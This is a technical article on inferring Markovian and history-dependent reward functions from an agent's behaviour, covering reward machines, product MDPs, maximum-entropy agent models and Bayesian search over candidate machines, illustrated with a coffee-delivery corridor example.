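# Inferring Markovian and non-Markovian reward functions from an agent's behaviour

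## Rewards, histories and the problem of inferring them from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. IRL represents the objective as a reward function, a rule that scores each step with a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the observed agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained neural network.

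Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action, but many objectives also depend on what happened earlier. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, give the examples of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence of operations, and legal procedures that require documents in a particular order. They suggest that such tasks are in practice more the norm than the exception. An observer inferring an agent's objective therefore has to determine whether the agent values states or sequences of events, as well as which ones.

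### Markov decision processes and two kinds of reward

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

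Discounting gives a reward t steps in the future a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The agent's return is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A policy gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions.

A Markovian reward depends only on the present transition, R(s, a, s′). Some authors write R(s, a) or R(s) instead. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states yields an R(s, a) with the same optimal behaviour, so long as the transition probabilities stay fixed. With a Markovian reward, the quantity that governs good decisions is the Q-value: the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally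 from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ].

An optimal agent picks an action with the highest Q-value. Since the Q-value depends only on the current state and the action, some stationary policy is always optimal.

A non-Markovian, or history-dependent, reward takes the whole history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … as its input. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of an agent rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. The Bellman equation no longer applies as it stands, because it assigns one value to each state and action, and the value of an action in a given state now depends on the history.

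Whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the modeller describes the state. If the state in the example included an entry for "request outstanding", the reward for delivery would depend on the state alone. A state description can make the transition probabilities Markovian and still leave the reward dependent on history. Bacchus and colleagues thought this was common, because it is usually easy to find a state space that captures a robot's movements but harder to find one that also captures its task.

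### The coffee task

A reward machine is a compact way to write a history-dependent reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a small grid that represents an office building. The agent must pick up coffee and take it to the office without stepping on any decorations.

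Without the decorations, the task fits into a corridor of three cells, with the coffee machine on the left, the hallway in the middle and the office on the right. The agent starts in the hallway and can move left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The only reward is 1, which the agent earns when it arrives at the office with coffee, and the episode then ends. The state is the agent's cell, with no record of whether it is carrying coffee.

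The reward machine's inputs are labels, symbols that record relevant events in this corridor. The left cell is labelled c (coffee), the right cell is labelled o (office), and the hallway has an empty label. The machine is a finite automaton, which means it has a fixed number of internal conditions, called nodes, and rules for moving between them. The coffee task needs three nodes: u₀ for "no coffee yet", u₁ for "coffee in hand" and u₂ for "delivered". At every step the machine reads the label of the cell the agent has just entered, moves to a node and outputs a reward.

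| Present node | Label | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | c | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | o or empty | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | o | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ | c or empty | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (delivered) | any | u₂ | 0 |

The original machine has a fourth node, which it enters if the agent breaks a decoration and from which no reward ever follows.

Suppose the agent sets off in the wrong direction and visits the office first:

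| Step | Move | Label | Node before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallway to office | o | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | office to hallway | empty | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | hallway to coffee machine | c | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee machine to hallway | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | hallway to office | o | u₁ → u₂ | 1 |

In both step 1 and step 5, the agent starts in the hallway, moves right and ends in the office. It receives a reward of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5, so no reward function R(s, a, s′) whose states are the cells can produce both rewards. With γ = 0.9, the four steps before the reward reduce this trajectory's return to 0.9⁴, about 0.66, while an agent that goes straight to the coffee machine and then to the office gets 0.9² = 0.81.

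This machine outputs a number that depends on its node and the label. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, call this a simple reward machine and treat it as a special case of a machine in which every node supplies a reward function over states and actions. In the general form, one node can express any Markovian reward. There are also history-dependent rewards that no reward machine can express. A finite automaton can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, which covers sequences, loops and conditions such as "coffee, then office". It cannot keep a count without an upper limit, so a reward machine cannot express a reward that keeps growing with every visit to the office.

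### How the product MDP restores the Markov property

The corridor and the machine can run side by side as a single system. Its states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine node, and researchers call it the product MDP. If L(s′) is the label of the next state and δ(u, L(s′)) is the node that the machine enters on reading it, the product has transition probabilities

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

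The environment state changes as before, and the current node u and the label L(s′) determine the next node u′. The machine also assigns the step's reward based on u and L(s′). The transition from (s, u) to (s′, u′) contains u and s′, which is enough to determine the reward, so the reward is Markovian in the product. Steps 1 and 5 of the trajectory are now different transitions, one from (hallway, u₀) and the other from (hallway, u₁).

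Three cells and three nodes make nine pairs, but an agent that starts in the hallway can reach only five: the hallway and the office without coffee, the coffee machine and the hallway with coffee, and the office after delivery. The Bellman equation applies to these pairs, and the resulting Q-values show that the best action in the hallway depends on the node. Before the agent has coffee, moving left has a value of γ² = 0.81 and moving right has a value of γ⁴, about 0.66. Once it has coffee, moving right has a value of 1 and moving left has a value of γ² = 0.81.

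Rens and Raskin prove that a policy has the same expected value in the environment with its reward machine as in the product of the two. Because some stationary policy is optimal in the product, an agent whose objective is a reward machine needs to remember only the current node, not its full history. But an onlooker who records only cells and moves sees the agent sometimes go left from the hallway and sometimes right, and has to explain why.

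### The inverse problem and two models of the agent

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the MDP except for its reward function R, and tries to recover R from evidence of behaviour. This evidence is either the complete policy or a set of recorded trajectories. When R is a reward machine, the observer sees neither the rewards nor the machine's nodes.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. One could assume that the agent is optimal, but then a single mistake would rule out the true reward. Skalse and Abate list two other standard models, in which mistakes are possible but improbable.

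The first is Boltzmann choice. In state s the agent takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and Q is the optimal Q-value from the Bellman equation. The parameter α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches the optimal policy. With a reward machine the same formula holds in the product, with (s, u) in place of s. In the coffee corridor with α = 10, the agent goes left from the hallway with probability 0.82 when it has no coffee, and right with probability 0.87 when it has some. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, set α at 50 in their experiments, and at that value the corridor agent errs in the hallway less than once in a thousand choices.

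The formula contains an odd assumption. Its Q-values are those of an agent that will behave perfectly from the next step on, and the Boltzmann agent will not. The second model, the maximum-entropy agent, removes this mismatch by making randomness part of the objective. At each step the agent receives its reward plus a bonus λH, where H is the entropy of its choice (a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally probable) and λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this combined objective is unique and has a familiar shape,

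P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / λ) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b) / λ),

but the "soft" Q-values satisfy a different recursion:

Q_soft(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ λ log Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / λ) ].

This recursion replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth maximum, which accounts for the randomness in the agent's future actions. The two recursions agree in the limit as λ tends to zero.

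For λ = 0.1, the counterpart of α = 10, the maximum-entropy agent in the corridor goes left with probability 0.71 when it has no coffee and right with probability 0.78 when it has coffee. Both probabilities are lower than for Boltzmann choice, because a detour prolongs the episode and the agent keeps collecting the entropy bonus until it delivers the coffee. The two models thus predict measurably different behaviour from the same reward.

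Skalse and Abate defend the maximum-entropy model as a rough description of limited rationality. For example, a traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster plan fails badly if they miss one train. Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that human behaviour is far more complicated than either formula.

### Origins in planning and in machine learning

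Work on history-dependent rewards began in planning, where the reward is known and the problem is how to act on it. Bacchus and colleagues wrote rewards as formulas in a logic for describing the past, with operators such as "once", "previously" and "since". The agent collects a formula's reward at every state where the formula is true of the history so far. The coffee task would be written as "at the office now, and once at the coffee machine". The same language can express deadlines and graded rewards, such as a larger reward for answering a request in one step than in three. Their algorithm attaches to each state a formula that summarises the relevant part of the past, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The product MDP does the same with nodes in place of formulas.

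The inverse problem originated separately, with Russell (1998), who posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal in an MDP. They found very many such rewards and offered three algorithms for choosing among them, two for a fully known policy and one for a finite set of trajectories.

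The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two purposes for inferring rewards: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a particular domain. The purpose affects how closely the inferred reward must match the real one. A robot that imitates a skilled driver can do well with a reward the driver never had, provided it leads to good driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the driver's actual reward.

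Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the agent as noisy and used the Boltzmann formula to compute the probability of each candidate reward given the observed actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also modelled the agent as noisy, but based their method on the principle of maximum entropy.

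Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018 for tasks whose reward function is already known. They argued that since programmers write this function anyway, they can give the learning algorithm access to its structure. An agent that knows its task has two stages can learn a separate set of Q-values for each node and update all of them from every experience, so a chance visit to the office helps it learn the second stage even before it has found any coffee. Other researchers then learned reward machines from data, which at first included the reward. Topper and colleagues removed that requirement, as did Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, which infers the machine from an optimal agent's policy. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends this work to records of visited states alone.

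### Why most methods assumed Markovian rewards

IRL assumes a Markovian reward partly because it took over the MDP from reinforcement learning, where *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) still describes this as the key assumption of the model. The assumption also saves a great deal of computation. Many IRL algorithms try a series of candidate rewards and must work out the optimal behaviour for each. Ramachandran and Amir say this step takes a lot of computation even for Markovian rewards, where the Bellman equation makes it manageable. For an arbitrary function of the history, the algorithm would have to search among policies that map whole histories to actions, and even the corridor has up to a million histories of twenty steps.

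A richer reward function is also more likely to overfit. For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, without the action, since the data in a typical IRL problem give little information about the value of individual actions. They also assumed a stationary policy, which allowed them to treat every observed pair of state and action as independent evidence and multiply the probabilities. Reward machines lose some of this simplicity. In the corridor, if every reward is either 0 or 1, there are 64 ways to assign rewards to the combinations of cell and move. A machine with three nodes and three labels has nine table entries, each with three possible next nodes and two possible rewards, which makes about ten million candidates. Many of these differ only in how their nodes are numbered, but the set is still much larger, so it is more likely to contain a machine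 that fits the data by accident.

A rich enough state makes many history-dependent rewards Markovian, so assuming a Markovian reward can be reasonable when the modeller has designed the task and knows which events matter. Even then, Bacchus and colleagues found that choosing the extra state variables well takes considerable cleverness. The choice is harder for someone observing another person's agent, because the variables to add depend on the objective the observer is trying to discover. For example, an observer who thinks of recording "carrying coffee" has already guessed half of the coffee task.

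## What each kind of reward predicts about behaviour

Without guessing the task, an observer who records only cells and moves in the coffee corridor can check whether the agent's choices in the hallway depend on where it has been. If a maximum-entropy agent sees the full state and has a Markovian reward, its choices do not depend on where it has been. A history-dependent reward is consistent with any behaviour unless the observer restricts the form the reward may take.

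### Why a Markovian reward implies a stationary policy

Take a maximum-entropy agent with a reward R(s, a, s′). Let V(s) be the largest total of discounted reward and entropy bonus that it can expect from state s onwards. This equals λ log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a) / λ), so the formula for the agent's policy π* becomes

λ log π*(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V(s).

Now consider a rival policy ρ that may use the whole history h, where h ends in state s. If the agent follows ρ for one step and acts optimally afterwards, its expected total is

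Σ_a ρ(a | h) [ Q_soft(s, a) − λ log ρ(a | h) ] = V(s) − λ KL(ρ(· | h) ‖ π*(· | s)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. An agent that follows ρ throughout incurs such a loss at every step, and the losses add up to

λ E_ρ [ Σ_t γᵗ KL(ρ(· | h_t) ‖ π*(· | s_t)) ].

This total is zero only if ρ agrees with π* after every history that the agent can reach. The optimal policy is therefore unique and stationary, even among all history-dependent policies. Given s, the rest of the history doesn't help predict future transitions or rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) rely on this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* when they consider only policies that depend on the state, which they note loses no generality. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020)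 states that the optimum is unique under any strongly convex penalty on the policy, not just with an entropy bonus.

The result is a prediction that an observer can test. For any two histories h and h′ that end in the same state,

P(a | s, h) = P(a | s, h′).

Boltzmann choice leads to the same equation more directly, because its formula uses only the Q-values of the current state. The coffee agent's behaviour violates this equation. With λ = 0.1, it goes left from the hallway with probability 0.71 before it has coffee and 0.22 afterwards, and no Markovian reward on the three cells can produce both numbers. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The two must lead to different nodes of the reward machine, so a single negative example rules out a machine with only one node.

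The prediction holds only if the state includes everything that bears on the agent's decision, including the time left if there is a deadline. Cao and colleagues also analyse agents with a fixed number of steps, whose optimal policy can change from step to step even though the reward stays the same. For example, an agent with one step left has no reason to set off for a reward three steps away. Limited memory or a partial view of the state can also make an agent's choices depend on the past.

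The agent must also be very close to optimal, because small departures from the optimal policy lose little reward. Suppose two actions are equally good, so that the optimal policy takes each with probability 0.5, but the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.6. The divergence is then about 0.02, and with λ = 0.1 the habit loses the agent 0.002 units of reward per visit. Training could easily stop before removing a habit that loses so little, and the agent's behaviour would then depend on history for reasons unrelated to its reward.

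### Why plain optimality predicts less

An agent that maximizes return without an entropy bonus can be indifferent between actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markovian reward gives each state a set of optimal actions, and that a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks from these sets. When a set contains more than one action, the agent may choose between them by any rule, including one that depends on the past.

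Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 for every arrival in the hallway. From either end, the best move is back to the hallway, and in the hallway left and right are equally good. An agent that goes left from the hallway to fetch coffee, then returns and goes right to take it to the office, is therefore behaving optimally if the record stops at delivery. A maximum-entropy agent with the same reward would go left with probability 0.5 on every visit to the hallway, because the entropy bonus favours an even split between equally good actions.

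Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward makes all actions optimal. So if the agent is assumed only to act optimally, history-dependent behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis that it has some Markovian reward. Such behaviour does narrow the candidate rewards, because if the agent switches between two actions in the same state, those actions must have equal Q-values there. An observer who has other reasons to believe that one of the actions is better can still reject the hypothesis.

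### A reward for every policy

The maximum-entropy model can refute a Markovian reward because it commits the agent to exact probabilities. But if the reward may depend on the action, the model can also reproduce any stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability. It is enough to set

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

To see why, let the agent follow some policy ρ under this reward. At each step, its expected reward plus entropy bonus is

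Σ_a ρ(a | s) [ λ log π(a | s) − λ log ρ(a | s) ] = −λ KL(ρ(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

This is never positive and is zero only when ρ and π agree, so the highest attainable total is zero and only π reaches it. The construction is a special case of a theorem by Cao and colleagues that describes all the rewards on states and actions that lead to a given policy.

The same calculation works if the whole history h replaces the state s. The reward r(h, a) = λ log π(a | h) then makes any history-dependent policy π optimal, again provided that every action has positive probability. Before the coffee agent has coffee, this reward is −0.034 for moving left from the hallway and −0.124 for moving right. Once it has coffee, the rewards are −0.151 for left and −0.025 for right. The reward doesn't refer to delivery and only penalizes the agent more for moves it rarely makes.

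The hypothesis that an agent has a Markovian reward rules out every policy that varies with history. An unrestricted history-dependent reward is compatible with any policy, so a model that uses one will always fit at least as well as a Markovian model, and its better fit is no evidence that the agent values sequences of events. Similarly, if an agent's choices depend only on the state, a Markovian reward on states and actions is certain to fit them, so a good fit is little evidence that this reward is the agent's objective.

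### Restrictions that give the models content

Reward machines exclude some behaviour because history can affect the agent only through the current node. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* expresses this in one equation. If τ is the sequence of states so far, L(τ) the corresponding sequence of labels and δ* the function that runs the machine on the whole sequence from its first node u₀, then

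π(a | s, τ) = π_prod(a | s, δ*(u₀, L(τ))),

where π_prod is the optimal policy in the product MDP.

A machine with k nodes allows at most k different sets of action probabilities in any one state. An agent that went left from the hallway with probability 0.7 on its first visit, 0.5 on its second and 0.3 on its third would need a machine with at least three nodes. If the number of nodes had no upper limit, the observer could assign a separate node to every history in the record and reproduce any pattern of behaviour. Shehab and colleagues assume that the observer knows an upper bound on the number of nodes.

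Fixed labels also rule out some behaviour. If two histories have the same sequence of labels, they lead to the same node, and the agent must act the same way after both whenever it is in the same state. If a larger building had two equally long routes to the office, neither passing a labelled cell, an agent that behaved differently in the office depending on its route could not be following any reward machine with those labels. This restriction disappears if the observer has to learn the labels too, as in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, because each state may then have its own label, in which case the label sequence records the entire route. Only the bound on the number of nodes still limits what the machine can explain.

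A further restriction is to let the reward depend on the state but not the action. Cao and colleagues work out when a stationary policy is consistent with such a reward. The values V(s) must satisfy one linear equation for each state-action pair, but there are only as many unknowns as states, so in general no solution exists.

In the corridor the condition is simple enough to check by hand. Treat the three cells as the whole state and let the agent move indefinitely. The reward for being in a cell is the same whichever way the agent moves next, so it cancels when the observer compares the two moves. The log-odds of right against left depend only on the values of the cells to which the moves lead:

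- at the coffee machine, λ log-odds = γ [V(hallway) − V(coffee machine)];
- in the hallway, λ log-odds = γ [V(office) − V(coffee machine)];
- in the office, λ log-odds = γ [V(office) − V(hallway)].

Adding the equations for the two ends gives the equation for the hallway, so the odds of moving right in the hallway must equal the product of the odds at the two ends. If the agent moves right with odds of 3 to 1 at the coffee machine and 1 to 2 in the office, it must move right with odds of 3 to 2 in the hallway, a probability of 0.6. Any other probability rules out every Markovian reward that ignores the action, even if the agent's behaviour is stationary. The equations also imply that two actions with the same effects are equally probable.

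Each move in the corridor leads to a different cell, so every move the agent has made can be recovered from the sequence of cells. A reward that ignores the action but depends on the whole sequence can therefore still reproduce λ log π(a | h). Bounding the number of nodes prevents this, because many histories must then share a node and hence the same values. The machines that Shehab and colleagues infer combine all three restrictions.

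### Data that hide history dependence

Even a well-restricted model cannot detect history dependence in data that discard the order of events. Many methods summarize behaviour by its discounted state-action frequencies,

μ(s, a) = E [ Σ_t γᵗ 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ],

where the term in the sum is γᵗ if the agent takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. For every history-dependent policy there is a stationary policy with exactly the same frequencies. To find it, let μ(s) be the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions and set

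π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s).

The reason is that the environment itself has no memory. If p₀ is the distribution of the first state, the frequencies of any policy satisfy

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

Replacing μ(s, a) with μ(s) π̃(a | s) turns this into the equation for the state frequencies of π̃. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two policies match in how often they visit each state and take each action there.

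*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) credits this theorem to Puterman (1994), and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces a proof to Borkar (1988). Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman seem to have been unaware of these proofs when they wrote *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), which extends the result to infinite state and action spaces and to some problems without discounting.

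In the simplest example, an agent in a single state alternates between two actions, A and B, starting with A. At a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted frequency of A is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + ⋯ = 5.263 and that of B is 0.9 + 0.9³ + ⋯ = 4.737. A memoryless policy that picks A with probability 0.526 and B with probability 0.474 has the same frequencies. The two policies therefore have the same expected return under any Markovian reward.

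Their action sequences differ, however, because the alternating agent never repeats an action, while the coin-flipping agent repeats its previous action about half the time. The chance that the coin-flipping agent produces ten actions in perfect alternation, starting with A, is about one in a thousand. A history-dependent reward can also distinguish the two agents. If every change of action earns 1, the alternating agent's return over ten actions is 9, while the coin-flipping agent's averages 4.5.

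Laroche and colleagues give a related example in which action A leaves the agent where it is and action B ends the episode. A policy that takes A three times and then takes B produces episodes of exactly four steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the matching stationary policy ends the episode with probability 0.212 at each step, so its episodes can be any length. They also prove that any finite run the original policy can produce has a positive probability under the matching one. A single record can therefore make the stationary policy very improbable but cannot rule it out.

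The matching policy depends on the discount factor, so comparing discount factors can sometimes show that an agent's policy is not stationary. At a discount factor of 0.5, the alternating agent's share of A rises to 0.667. A stationary policy would have the same share at every discount factor, so an observer who knew the shares at both discount factors could tell that the agent was not following one. But if the agent tosses a fair coin for its first action and alternates from then on, the share is 0.5 at every discount factor, and the observer cannot distinguish it from a stationary agent by these shares.

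Lazzati and Metelli report that most existing imitation methods look for the memoryless policy whose state-action frequencies best match the expert's. Their examples include behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's choices state by state, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). This approach is sensible for imitation because matching frequencies guarantee an expected return close to the expert's under any Markovian reward. However, it is poorly suited to testing whether the expert's reward is Markovian, since a memoryless policy leaves out any dependence of the expert's actions on earlier history.

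It also loses information about risk. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step task in which every memoryless policy's distribution of returns differs from that of a history-dependent expert by at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in returns that would turn one distribution into the other. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so this is a large share of the maximum possible return.

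### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

So far the question has been which rewards could explain a given policy. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether a designer who starts with a task can always find a Markovian reward that expresses it. They considered three definitions of a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked, and the third is a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that under each definition there are tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

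Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. The agent acts once in state s₀, moves to s₁ whatever it did, and acts again. The task is to take each action exactly once, so the good trajectories are (a₁, a₂) and (a₂, a₁), and the bad ones are (a₁, a₁) and (a₂, a₂). Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in s₀, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in s₁:

| Trajectory | Wanted? | Return |
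|---|---|---|
| a₁, then a₂ | yes | x₁ + γy₂ |
| a₂, then a₁ | yes | x₂ + γy₁ |
| a₁, then a₁ | no | x₁ + γy₁ |
| a₂, then a₂ | no | x₂ + γy₂ |

The returns of the two good trajectories add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do those of the two bad ones. No values of x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ can therefore give both good trajectories higher returns than both bad ones. A reward that also depends on the first action solves the problem by giving 1 when the second action differs from the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes later work in which a simple procedure for constructing states resolves a counterexample of this kind.

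A more natural example is the instruction to pick any direction on a grid and keep moving in it. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a Markovian reward makes all four optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell the agent can reach, so a policy that keeps changing direction is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that decides whether a task has a Markovian reward and finds one if it exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes the discounted state-action frequencies of each acceptable policy and of every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear program for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and the others lower ones. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting,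 in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markovian reward, and the share with a Markovian reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

These theorems concern deterministic policies in a finite environment that the designer knows completely. Abel and colleagues left history-dependent rewards and a general description of which tasks are inexpressible to future work. Skalse and Abate give conditions for when a task is expressible for some classes of task, including those with several separate rewards.

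Even when the theorems show that no Markovian reward can express a task, the agent's behaviour may not reveal this. By Skalse and Abate's characterization, for any deterministic stationary policy there is a Markovian reward that makes it the only optimal policy. Suppose an agent has learned to keep moving in one direction and happens always to choose left. Its behaviour fits a reward for moving left perfectly, and no amount of data from the same environment would reveal that going right would have served its task equally well. If it instead picks a new direction at random in each episode, any single episode still looks stationary. An observer would have to compare episodes to notice that, in the same cell, the agent's last move predicts its next one.

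A stationary policy can be optimal for an objective that no Markovian reward can express. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that receives two kinds of reward and wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected totals. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markovian reward ranks policies in the same way. They add that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. But the expected totals depend only on state-action frequencies, so by the equal-frequency theorem some stationary policy always does at least as well as any history-dependent one. Suppose there is one state, action A gives a reward of 1 of the first kind, and action B gives a reward of 1 of the second kind. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing by a fair coin earns an expected 5 of each, while strict alternation earns 5.26 of one and 4.74 of the other, so the coin is better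 for this objective. A maximum-entropy agent whose reward is zero also chooses between A and B with equal probability.

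## Fitting reward machines and task rules by likelihood

Once an observer has fixed the labels and limited the number of nodes, every reward machine gives a definite prediction about behaviour, so the observer can rank machines by how probable they make the recorded actions. Many methods for learning reward machines solve an easier problem, because the learner also sees the rewards. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu et al., 2020) uses a satisfiability solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in stored trajectories. Rens and Raskin have the agent try chosen sequences of events and note the rewards, following Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds an automaton from the answers to such queries. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus et al., 2021) extends this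 approach to rewards that are partly random, as when one coffee in ten is too weak to earn a reward.

An observer who sees the rewards can use them to rule out a machine, just as the coffee agent's two arrivals at the office, one worth 0 and the other 1, ruled out every Markovian reward on the cells. When the rewards are hidden, the observer has to work out how an agent with the candidate reward would behave and compare this with the record. Because the agent is noisy, a recorded action can make a candidate less likely but can't rule it out. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* instead turns differences in the agent's policy into constraints that a machine must satisfy.

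### Scoring a candidate machine

Topper and colleagues adapted the Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir, which scores Markovian rewards using state-action pairs. Fitting a reward machine requires more information than these pairs contain, so each observation becomes a triple (s_i, λ_i, a_i), where λ_i is the sequence of labels the agent has seen before taking action a_i in state s_i. The observer also knows the transition probabilities, the labels, the number of nodes n in the machine and the finite set of possible reward values.

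Running λ_i through a candidate machine R gives the node u_i that the machine would have reached, and so a state (s_i, u_i) of the product MDP. The same record can therefore pass through different nodes under different candidates. Topper and colleagues then solve the product MDP for its optimal Q-values and apply the Boltzmann formula to each observed action:

P(D | R) ∝ Π_i exp(α Q_R(s_i, u_i, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(α Q_R(s_i, u_i, b)).

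D is the whole data set. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every candidate machine, so they cancel when the observer compares the likelihoods of two machines.

Suppose the corridor agent goes left from the hallway to the coffee machine, comes back, and goes right to the office. With γ = 0.9 and α = 10, these three moves have probabilities of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.87 under the true machine, and their product is 0.51. A rival machine differs in one row of the table, where arriving at the office without coffee also earns 1 and ends the task. Under the rival, the first move is a mistake and has probability 0.13. The other two probabilities are unchanged, so the product is 0.08. One delivery favours the true machine by a factor of 6.3, and ten such deliveries by a factor of about 100 million. All of this evidence comes from the agent's choice in the hallway before it has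 coffee, because the two machines predict the same behaviour everywhere else on the route.

The method combines the likelihood with a prior, a probability for each machine before any data. Topper and colleagues began with a uniform prior but found it useful to favour machines in which most events change nothing. In their prior, each table entry has a probability of 3/4 of paying zero and a probability of 3/5 of leaving the node unchanged, and the other rewards and nodes share the remaining probability equally. The prior of a machine is the product of these probabilities over all its entries. Among machines with n nodes and G possible rewards, a machine in which i entries pay zero and j leave the node unchanged therefore has a prior proportional to

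[3(G − 1)]^i · [1.5(n − 1)]^j.

In the corridor, the rival machine has one more rewarded entry and one more change of node than the true machine. Each makes the rival three times less probable, so the prior favours the true machine by a factor of nine.

### Searching for the best machine

Ramachandran and Amir drew many rewards from the posterior, the distribution that combines prior and likelihood, and averaged them. Reward machines can't be averaged in this way, since there is no node halfway between "no coffee yet" and "coffee in hand". Topper and colleagues instead looked for the single most probable machine using simulated annealing, a random search that always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, so it can escape a machine that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A "temperature" T, which falls during the search, controls how readily it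 accepts worse candidates.

In early trials the search changed one table entry at a time and got stuck, because moving from a poor machine to a better one often requires changing several entries at once. The published version redraws each entry with a probability that starts at one half and falls until only one or two entries change per step.

The second difficulty concerned α. If α is too low, machines that fit the data worse than the true one can look more plausible. If it is high, even similar machines have wildly different likelihoods, and the search can hardly move. The standard remedy is to accept a worse machine R₂ in place of R₁ with a probability equal to the ratio of their posteriors raised to the power 1/T, but this flattens the prior along with the likelihood. At T = 300, the factor of nine in the corridor example would shrink to 1.007. Topper and colleagues therefore applied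 the temperature to the likelihood alone, and accepted R₂ with probability

min{ 1, [P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂) / P(R₁) }.

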